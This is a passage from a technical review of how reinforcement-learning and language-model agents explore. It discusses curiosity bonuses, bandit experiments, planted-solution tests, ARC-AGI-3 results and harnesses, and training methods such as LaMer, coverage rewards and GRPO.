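HyperX closely matches Byrnes's claim that a beginner needs a curiosity term, which developers may be able to switch off later. In the forward-or-backward test, the kind of case he has in mind, even correct beliefs didn't help without a bonus. First-Explore shows that an agent can learn to explore without a bonus when exploring loses points, but it doesn't show this for cases where reward is rare. In its tests, random actions constantly hit treasures and traps, which is why the random agent lost 5.5 points in the treasure rooms. If the exploiter never scored, the explorer would have nothing to learn from.

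The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than Byrnes's. Something has to lead a beginner to its first rewards, but it doesn't have to be a curiosity term if designers can write easier versions of the task or find records of someone solving it. His argument is strongest for problems where designers can do neither. It applies less to the language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* and in the work of Lin and colleagues, because those models weren't beginners.

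## How well pretrained language models explore unfamiliar environments

A language model trained on a large body of human text starts a new task with expectations about which actions are worth trying and what their results mean, so it isn't a beginner in Byrnes's sense. This *pretrained prior* can guide much of the exploration that designers have used a novelty bonus to encourage, but it can also lead a model to act on expectations it has never tested.

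Most of the evidence comes from tests of *in-context exploration*, in which a model's weights stay fixed and it learns only from the history in its input. The model receives no reward for novelty during these tests, so any bonus that shaped its behaviour was applied earlier, in training.

### How a prior can replace a search for novelty

In the 20-choice task, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million tries. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 at every choice because it has read about similar tasks, it succeeds about once in eight tries (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An agent with a count-based bonus can also solve this task, but the bonus draws it to each new state in turn, including useless ones, most of which an agent with a good prior would skip.

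The prior also helps an agent interpret results. If a programming agent gets the message "file not found", it can infer that the path is probably wrong and that listing the folder would help. An agent without the prior would see only a new string of characters, and a novelty bonus would reward that string like any other new one.

A wrong prior can make a model do worse than choosing at random. If the model gives 0.9 probability to the wrong option at six of the 20 choices, it succeeds about once in 4.4 million tries. A wrong prior can also stop the model from exploring, as it does for the agent in the two-arm problem that starts out almost certain the unknown arm is worthless. A discouraging name for that arm might be enough to give a language model such a prior.

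### Bandits with misleading names

The first careful tests were discouraging. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) described simple bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A model explored satisfactorily in only one set-up, in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each arm's results computed by outside code. In many other runs, the model settled on one arm early and never went back to the best one.

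Those models are long out of date, but bandits are still useful because they show exactly where a model's exploration goes wrong. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) adapted the best prompt from 2024 and changed only the names of the arms. One of their scenarios has three fields to farm, with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one version the fields have random names such as "f4tjo5". In others the names are ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest") or types of land ("Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills", "Arid Desert"). Helpful names match the rewards, while misleading versions swap the names of the best and worst fields.

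The table gives each model's *regret*, the reward it missed by not always choosing the best field. Always choosing the best field scores 0, always choosing the worst scores 1, and random choice averages 0.5. The last row shows UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each field's average reward and picks the field with the highest total. A field's bonus shrinks as the algorithm chooses it. UCB1 uses the bonus to choose fields and doesn't add it to a training reward.

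| Model | Random names | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Land types, helpful | Land types, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini did as well as UCB1, the algorithm with the exploration bonus. With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo did better than UCB1, because it has to try every field and they could go almost straight to the best one. But when the ranks were misleading, Qwen and OLMo did worse than random choice. In this condition, OLMo's regret in a scenario about recommending clothes was 1.00, meaning it picked the worst item on every turn.

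Starting with a field called "Highest" is reasonable, since such names are usually accurate, but it is a mistake to keep choosing it without trying the other two. Trying each of them once loses at most 75 points in total, while staying with the wrong field loses 50 points every turn.

Models can have associations with reward values as well as names. When Austin and colleagues changed the averages to −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more and the names misled them less. These are the original averages minus 100, so the best way to explore hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from text to treat a positive reward as good enough and a negative one as a sign to try something else.

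The names mostly did not mislead Gemini, although its regret rose to 0.56 when real-world names were misleading in the clothing scenario. All three models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the experiment is better evidence of how a prior can mislead a model than of how often this happens to the most capable agents.

### Planted solutions that agents left alone

Bandit names mislead a model about its options, but a model can also fail to explore because it expects a task to follow a familiar routine and ignores whatever doesn't fit. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested this by planting a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it, a method called solution injection.

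The researchers tested agents on three sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench involves jobs done by typing commands, SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing real software bugs, and AppWorld involves everyday chores, such as managing email, in simulated apps. In the first two, the researchers put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page and described it there as returning the complete solution to the task. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), GLM-4.7, or versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further. Each agent attempted every task ten times.

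| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Success of gpt-oss-120b without and with a planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% and 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% and 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | up to 6.3% | 40.5% and 43.1% |

A solution counted as "used" if any command mentioned it, even one that only opened the file, so the measure is generous. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5 per cent of runs but called the command in 0.5 per cent.

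On SWE-Bench Verified, agents with a file editor as well as the command line repaired more faults than agents with only the command line, but in every configuration they were less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues think that an agent with an editor goes straight to its usual editing routine without first looking round. The editor didn't merely delay use of the solution, because the agents that used it did so at about the same point with or without the editor, typically around the 15th to 18th step. Some agents may have left the solution alone because they regarded using it as cheating, but that doesn't easily explain why their tools made a difference.

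Reasoning effort mattered even more on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used 18 per cent of the solutions it saw at low effort, 37 per cent at medium and 46 per cent at high. In AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every level. Telling agents to explore before acting raised their success on the original tasks by an average of 2.6 points. On Terminal-Bench, the prompt that worked best with planted solutions also worked best without them.

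Narrow training had the opposite effect. The researchers trained one copy of Command A on successful runs from AppWorld and another on successful runs from a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2 per cent against 34.5). But the broadly trained copy was more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts (69.0 per cent against 65.8) and to use the planted solution at least once (41.5 against 26.9). The narrow copy's attempts were more alike, so extra attempts added less. Both copies learned by imitation, so this isn't a direct test of how reinforcement learning affects exploration.

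These agents already had enough reason to open the strange file, because reading it took one command and guaranteed success. A novelty bonus might have made them open it, but an agent that estimated the value of information well would have done so just to complete its task. These agents estimated that value poorly, and more reasoning and broader training improved their estimates without a bonus.

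### ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated rules or goal

A routine doesn't help when the agent doesn't know the environment's rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built such environments for a benchmark it launched in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each is a small game on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions on what these actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by playing through increasingly difficult levels.

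The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, which removes the kind of clue that misled models in the bandit tests. They rely only on what *ARC-AGI-3* calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide and that some things move with a purpose. Random play almost never beats a level after the introductory one. The designers required every later level to remain unbeaten after a million random steps.

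*ARC-AGI-3* describes the agent as choosing what to aim for partly from "its own intrinsic drive", but the standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. A model that explores to discover what winning involves is doing its assigned task, so it can succeed without curiosity for its own sake.

The score measures how few actions the agent needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the middle-ranked person among those who finished it. Then

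level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it earns 25 per cent for the level. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human baseline, so an agent that finishes a level earns at least 4 per cent. Beating the baseline earns slightly more, up to a ratio of 1.15, but this can't make up for levels the agent never finished.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 6.7 per cent.

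This score penalises too much exploration as well as too little. Every action that tests something counts against the agent unless it saves actions later. An agent that kept looking for new things after it understood a game would lose points, like the bandit agent that kept returning to the worthless arm. The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason at length before each one without losing points. The models also aren't told how ARC Prize will score them.

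### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

At launch, the leading models scored below 1 per cent on the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize keeps off the web and which are harder than the 25 public ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder.

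The largest jump came on 3 September, with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard *harness*, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and inputs, and 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses more of OpenAI's own memory features. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December, and the figures in the last three rows come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

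| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra originally reported that the model did better than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. According to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), which gives the same 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, ARC Prize then revised five of its metrics. Most people also fall short of a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, because many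 people don't finish every level and slow play lowers the score.

These models can therefore explore an unfamiliar game, work out its goal and stop exploring in time to win efficiently. Random actions can't explain such scores, and if ARC Prize has kept these games private, neither can prior knowledge of them.

### What the harness contributes

The gap between the two Astra scores may come from the model losing its earlier reasoning, rather than from the harness doing the exploring. OpenAI gives this simpler explanation based on GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

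OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model wrote a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to restart its reasoning.

Both settings restore memory without giving any advice about exploring. Memory is one of Gwern's conditions for curiosity to emerge, and the simulated bird that kept going back to empty corridors lacked it. A model gains little from experimenting in a new game if it will forget what it concluded.

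Results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this account. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, but only from 98.4 to 98.6 per cent with the provider adapter. Extra reasoning apparently helped most when the model had to reconstruct what it had already learned.

Some other harnesses do tell the model how to explore. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one called Schema, which has the model play like a physicist:

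1. Identify the objects on the screen and the properties that matter.
2. Write the rules of the game as a computer program.
3. Compare the program's predictions with what has happened so far, and correct it.
4. Use the program to plan the next moves.

Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models, though it used the second model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Schema adds nothing to a reward, so it isn't an exploration bonus, but its designers wrote part of the exploration strategy by hand. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent.

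This is why ARC Prize has been wary of harnesses. In an early trial, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. A harness made for particular games can contain its designers' understanding of them and be useless elsewhere. According to The Decoder, however, Chollet considers general settings fair if they weren't developed for the benchmark and any customer can use them, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

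Stronger models also seem to need less instruction. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. Schema's prompts have weaker models do something similar. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, had earlier used a deliberately light harness around Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize's account of that entry, the team credited its gains to better base models and the use of images as well as text, and found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance.

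### What ARC-AGI-3 leaves open

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model can choose scientific experiments well. ARC-AGI-3 offers few moves to choose from, and each takes little computing. In scientific research, each experiment can take days of computing, and a researcher has to choose which to run from countless possibilities.

ARC-AGI-3 contains as little familiar content as its designers could manage, whereas models have read an enormous amount about science. Having read thousands of papers may help a model skip uninformative experiments, but it would help less in a field that nobody has written about.

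The results with planted solutions seem to conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 results, since the agents in the planted-solution tests missed something much easier to find than the rules of a game. Part of the difference is that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra. The tasks also differ, because a model can't make progress in an ARC-AGI-3 game without investigating, whereas a model repairing software can often succeed by following a routine, without looking at the unusual file. Until someone tests the newest models with planted solutions, it isn't clear whether they have overcome this weakness or ARC-AGI-3 doesn't expose it.

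### The missing information about training rewards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full set of rewards they use to train their leading models. The models' results on ARC-AGI-3 show strong exploration, but the developers may have used an exploration bonus in training.

Several kinds of training could lead to the same scores. A developer might reward only success and rely on the pretrained prior to produce the first successes. They might also add an entropy term to keep the model's attempts varied, or reward useful intermediate steps. Or they might give a bonus for novelty or information during part of training and then remove it, as HyperX does. In every case the finished model would play without a bonus, so nobody could tell how it was trained by watching it play.

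Another possibility is practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate many such games and train a model on them. If the only reward were for winning, this would be the method that produced AdA, and good results would support the view that varied tasks and task reward are enough. But the test games would then be less unfamiliar than they appear. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

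In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the model impressive on the day of its release but was disappointed at how little anyone outside OpenAI knew about how it works. He thinks the key unknown is how robustly the model can model new environments.

The scores weaken the claim that a capable agent needs a constant bonus in order to explore, because these models did not fail even though they received no such reward while they played. The scores don't show whether the models needed one earlier. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with an exploration reward and one without, and compare them in environments that neither has seen.

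## Task reward against an explicit exploration reward in training language agents

Nobody has published such a test for a leading model, but researchers have trained much smaller ones with and without an exploration reward. In December 2025, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Yulun Jiang, Liangze Jiang and colleagues) introduced LaMer and found that a language model could learn to explore from task reward alone. Five months later, *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that training on task reward alone made models explore less, and that rewarding them for exploring also made them better at their tasks.

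Both groups used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. LaMer's agents could use what they learned in a later attempt at the same task, while the task-trained agents in *Look Before You Leap* had only one attempt. This difference may explain why the findings look contradictory.

### How LaMer credits a failed attempt

LaMer gives the model up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting position, and stops as soon as one succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently. Its input for the next attempt contains this reflection and a record of the failed attempt. The weights stay fixed between attempts, as in the meta-reinforcement learning described earlier.

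Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that follows it in the same attempt. LaMer adds a share of the reward from later attempts:

Gₙ(t) = gₙ(t) + γ × gₙ₊₁(0) + γ² × gₙ₊₂(0) + …

Here gₙ(t) is the reward from step t to the end of attempt n, and gₙ₊₁(0) is the reward for the whole of the next attempt. The discount γ is 0.6 by default. A success earns 10 points. If the model fails twice and then succeeds, and we ignore any discount within an attempt, its actions get a credit of 10 in the third attempt, 6 in the second and 3.6 in the first. Ordinary training would give the two failed attempts no credit. The reward from the next attempt also trains the reflections, so the model learns to write helpful ones.

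This changes which strategy is best. Suppose a model can play to win, with probability p of success in each attempt, and learn nothing from its failures. Or it can spend the first attempt investigating, which guarantees that it fails the first attempt and wins the second. Under LaMer, investigating is worth 6 points, while playing to win is worth

10p × [1 + 0.6(1 − p) + 0.36(1 − p)²]

This comes to 4.8 points when p is 0.3 and about 7 when p is 0.5, so investigating is better if p is below about 0.4. If the model has only one attempt, investigating earns nothing, so playing to win is better for any p above zero.

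### What LaMer gained

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. For each task, LaMer trained on eight sets of three linked attempts and the ordinary method on 24 separate attempts, so both used the same amount of experience. The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, with three hidden mines that stay in place between linked attempts; and Webshop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates in per cent.

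| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | Ordinary training with memory, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer beat the ordinary model by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 11, 14 and 19, with the last two swapped. In a fairer comparison, where the ordinary model can also read its earlier attempts and reflections, LaMer leads by 8, 14 and 15 points.

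On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better by the third, as one would expect from an agent that gives up early reward for information. But when the researchers repeated both tests with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt, so its advantage doesn't always require giving up early reward.

The gain on Sokoban probably has little to do with gathering information, because the whole board is visible and the rules are known. The agent has to find the mistakes in its plan. An ablation that removed one part of the method at a time supports this. Without reflections, success on Sokoban fell to 34.8 per cent, below ordinary training, while LaMer still reached 69.5 per cent on MineSweeper and 89.3 per cent on Webshop, where the agent has to uncover hidden facts. Keeping the reflections and dropping the record of past attempts worked best on all three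 tasks, with 56.4 per cent on Sokoban, 80.5 per cent on MineSweeper and 92.8 per cent on Webshop, perhaps because the reflections were shorter and more focused than the record.

A second ablation varied the discount factor. Sokoban and Webshop did best at 0.6, but MineSweeper did better at 0.9. LaMer gives no reward for novelty, but its designers still set the discount factor by hand, which determines how much later success counts and therefore how much exploration is worthwhile.

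What the model learned carried over to harder and unfamiliar tasks. With the most boxes or mines tested, LaMer was still ahead by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. The researchers also trained models on four kinds of chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks involving cooling an object, against 58.1 for ordinary training, and on 50.2 per cent of tasks involving two objects, against 36.0. The main drawback was that training took about twice as long, because the model has to make linked attempts one after another.

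Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* reports that training on linked attempts consistently beats training on the outcome of single searches. *MAGE* (2026) keeps LaMer's credit across attempts but rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. Before discounting, these improvements add up to the score of the last attempt, so a poor start doesn't reduce the total reward if the model finishes well.

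### Paying a model to look around

Ye and colleagues measured exploration separately from success. They put a model in a text environment with no task, asked it to find out as much as it could, and gave it up to 100 steps. Their measure, exploration checkpoint coverage, is the share of a preset list that the model discovers:

coverage = checkpoints found ÷ checkpoints on the list

A checkpoint can be a place, an object or a possible action, such as opening a particular drawer. The environments were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and TextCraft (combining materials according to hidden recipes).

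Qwen3-4B covered 28.5 per cent of the checkpoints before training and 18.8 per cent after reinforcement learning on tasks alone. Coverage for an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, most of the drop came in ScienceWorld and TextCraft, while coverage in ALFWorld fell only from 35.5 to 32.8 per cent.

Some of the decline may have occurred because the models stopped early. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37 to 63 steps before training, depending on the environment, and 7 to 12 afterwards. In one published example, a model trained to complete tasks was placed in a bedroom without a task and declared itself done on its first step. Stopping early in that situation isn't good evidence of how the model would explore if it needed information for a task.

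The task-trained model's behaviour during tasks is better evidence. In failed runs, it repeated actions 63.4 per cent of the time, looked for information 1.0 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error. In one run, it tried to cool a mug with a fridge it wasn't standing next to, and it was still repeating the command when it ran out of steps.

To correct this, Ye and colleagues gave the model no task in one of every six training runs and rewarded it for coverage instead. In the other five, they rewarded only success at a task. In testing, the model either started the task at once or first explored without knowing the task and wrote a summary to use later. The table gives average success across the three environments.

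| Training of Qwen3-4B | Starting the task at once | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage reward only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both rewards | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The coverage reward raised success by 3.3 points even when the model did not explore beforehand. The gain was 5.9 points in ALFWorld, 3.7 in TextCraft and only 0.3 in ScienceWorld. In failed runs, repeated actions fell to 24.9 per cent, and the model recovered from about a fifth of its errors. A separate exploration phase added another 2.3 points. The extra steps didn't help the task-trained model, so the benefit depended on the model's ability to use them.

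Training on coverage alone more than doubled the original success rate, although the model never received a reward for completing a task. It probably learned which commands work and what they do, and this knowledge is useful for almost any task in these environments.

The ratio of task runs to exploration runs has to be tuned, much like the weight β on an ordinary bonus. In ALFWorld, five task runs for each exploration run gave the highest success rate, 90.5 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for task reward alone. Success fell to 82.7 per cent with three exploration runs for each task run, and to 60.9 per cent with ten.

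The coverage reward is an exploration bonus, even though the model earns it in separate runs. It is also more hand-designed than a count of visited states. Ye and colleagues wrote different rules for each environment to extract checkpoints from the game's internal data, such as the list of crafting recipes in TextCraft. A real website or company network doesn't come with a complete list of things to discover. However, the reward avoids the noisy television problem, because each checkpoint counts only once and random static isn't a checkpoint.

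### Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and the question of scale

Without any extra training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5 per cent of the checkpoints on the same test, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 covered 49.3 per cent. Ye and colleagues then gave each model's summaries to an untrained Qwen3-4B to use on the tasks. Its success rose by 8.6 points with Claude's summaries and by 2.0 with GPT-4.1's, but fell with summaries from the small open models. Shallow exploration can be worse than none because it fills the input with incomplete or misleading notes.

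Claude's score shows that a model can explore these environments thoroughly without a coverage reward for them, but not that scale is the reason. The developers haven't disclosed the models' sizes or the rewards used to train them, and Claude also took more steps, averaging 62 to 98 against 25 to 51 for GPT-4.1. Among the open models, Qwen3-4B covered more than the larger Qwen2.5-7B, so size wasn't the only factor.

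Lin and colleagues tested the effect of scale more cleanly, because they trained every size of Qwen3 in the same way. Going from 4 to 14 billion parameters helped most on the third linked attempt and least on the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. The larger models may have used the first attempt to gather information. These results and the later ones on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that stronger models need less help to explore, but together they don't separate the effect of size from that of training.

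### Why both results can be right

The two groups agree that single-attempt training makes a model's attempts more alike. Jiang and colleagues found this by sampling each model repeatedly on the same tasks. LaMer preserved more of the original model's variety than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and it also succeeded more often. The groups disagree only about the remedy, with LaMer changing which rewards count and *Look Before You Leap* adding a reward for exploration.

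The likely explanation is the incentive in the example above, where investigating was worthwhile only because a later attempt counted. But the number of attempts matters less than whether the agent can use what it learns while its actions still earn credit. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten kinds of text task, including twenty questions, Battleship and a murder mystery. The model has only one attempt to solve a task, but it can't succeed without gathering information first. For training, their method, Paprika, collects at least 20 separate attempts at each task, with extra randomness in the model's choices. Training then favours the quickest success over a randomly chosen worse attempt.

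The Paprika training method raised average success by 47 per cent of its original level, with no reward for novelty. After training on the other nine kinds of task, the model identified the best arm of a bandit 62.25 per cent of the time, up from 42.25, but transfer to Mastermind was minimal. Tajwar and colleagues distinguish this kind of curiosity from intrinsic motivation, because the model learns to look only for what the task requires. They note that the method needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

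Incentives don't fully explain the results in *Look Before You Leap*, though. An agent that has to find and cool a mug already has a reason to search the kitchen, and to try something else when a command fails, because both help it succeed in the same attempt. The task-trained model often did neither, so training failed to teach exploration even where the task reward favoured it. This is a milder form of the starting problem that Byrnes describes. A longer series of attempts might help, since the agent could try again after a failed search, but an added reward for exploring can also help directly.

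Single-attempt training does not always narrow exploration. Lin and colleagues counted how many new states a model visited on its second attempt after failing the first. The original Qwen3-8B visited 1.64 on average, the version trained on single attempts visited 4.11, and the version trained on linked attempts visited 4.69. The two trained versions explored similar amounts, but their success on the third attempt differed more. The single-attempt version succeeded 45 per cent of the time in a maze and 21 per cent in Mastermind, compared with 55 and 59 per cent for the linked-attempt version. Much of the benefit of linked attempts may therefore come from using information better rather than collecting more of it. Lin and colleagues also trained without an entropy term and never told the model to reflect on its failures, but it began to do so anyway.

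### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have compared training on linked attempts with training on an exploration reward. Ye and colleagues didn't test a model trained on linked attempts, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test one trained with an exploration bonus. Both used Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, but Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer on only four of the six kinds of chore, so the two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable. It is also unclear whether a coverage reward would improve LaMer or be redundant because LaMer already credits attempts for later success.

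The best evidence that a bonus can help in a single attempt comes from Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. Their agent loses a small amount, one-fortieth of the reward for success, whenever it sees an observation that it has already seen in the same episode. Over an episode, the total penalty is

penalty = (1/40) × success reward × (observations − distinct observations)

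For an episode of fixed length, this penalty has the same effect as a small bonus for each new observation. But an agent can't build up a positive reward by wandering, because it can only avoid the penalty. The penalty also requires much less knowledge of the environment than a list of checkpoints, since the program only has to compare pieces of text.

Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld with identical settings, except that one copy received a penalty meant to encourage exploration. In rooms that neither copy had seen in training, the penalized copy repeated observations in 36.6 per cent of steps, compared with 61.8 per cent for the other. It found the object it needed in 85.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 64.8 per cent, and completed more tasks. Its lead in task success appeared only after the first 50 training steps, when it was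 already exploring more widely. No one has reported a two-copy test like this for the leading models, and this one comes close, although it compares the penalty only with single-attempt task reward.

Memory alone may not make a bonus unnecessary either. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, had a model write and store a one-sentence tip after each attempt. In some later attempts, the model could read up to ten relevant tips, and part of the training taught it to perform as well without them. One task was to focus on a red light bulb that wasn't in the room. Without tips, the model gave the focus command anyway and failed, but after reading a tip about that failure, it went to look in the workshop.

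On ScienceWorld, where scores run from −100 to 100, this method averaged 75.9 even without tips at test time, against 33.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Although the memory linked the attempts, the objective still credited each one only for its own reward. Liu and colleagues also included a novelty reward of 1/n, where n is the number of similar states already seen. When they removed it on one task, mixing paints, learning levelled off at a lower score. Replacing it with RND's bonus gave about the same final score, so the agent needed some novelty reward, but not specifically 1/n.

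Liu and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, so both demonstrations that a novelty term helps come from small models. Dupty and colleagues expect that larger models may get stuck less often, in which case there would be less for their penalty to correct.

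## Whether reinforcement learning on reasoning problems needs bonuses

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Exploring here means trying different solutions rather than searching rooms or testing commands. The model receives no reward until it finishes a solution, much like the agent that has to make 20 correct choices in a row. Unlike that agent, it starts with a prior from pretraining.

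### How a model learns from checked answers

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. Sample several solutions to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Check the final answers, and give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Turn each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
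4. Make solutions with positive scores more likely and solutions with negative scores less likely.

If only one solution in a group of eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### How coverage limits learning

Training can reinforce a correct solution only after the model has produced one. It therefore depends on coverage, the probability that the model already gives to good solutions. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

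1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per try | Chance of a success in 16 tries | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem with each sample, designers can draw more samples, but at one in a million they would need almost 700,000 for an even chance of a single success.

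Practice on easier problems can make a model more likely to solve a hard problem it has never solved, because hard and easy problems share steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this is how models come to solve problems they could not solve before. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If practice on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 80 per cent, it succeeds about once in nine. Rewarding correct answers can therefore be enough for a model to learn to solve some hard problems without a bonus.

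A poor starting model can also learn the wrong method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses cases in which a bad method sometimes reaches the right answer. If the model rarely chooses the right step, choosing it may not clearly increase the reward, and training can strengthen the bad method instead.

### What a bonus can save in theory

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs of exploring: the number of answers the model generates, and the number that someone has to check. They measure the starting model by a coverage coefficient:

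C = the largest value of (probability of an answer under the best policy ÷ its probability under the base model)

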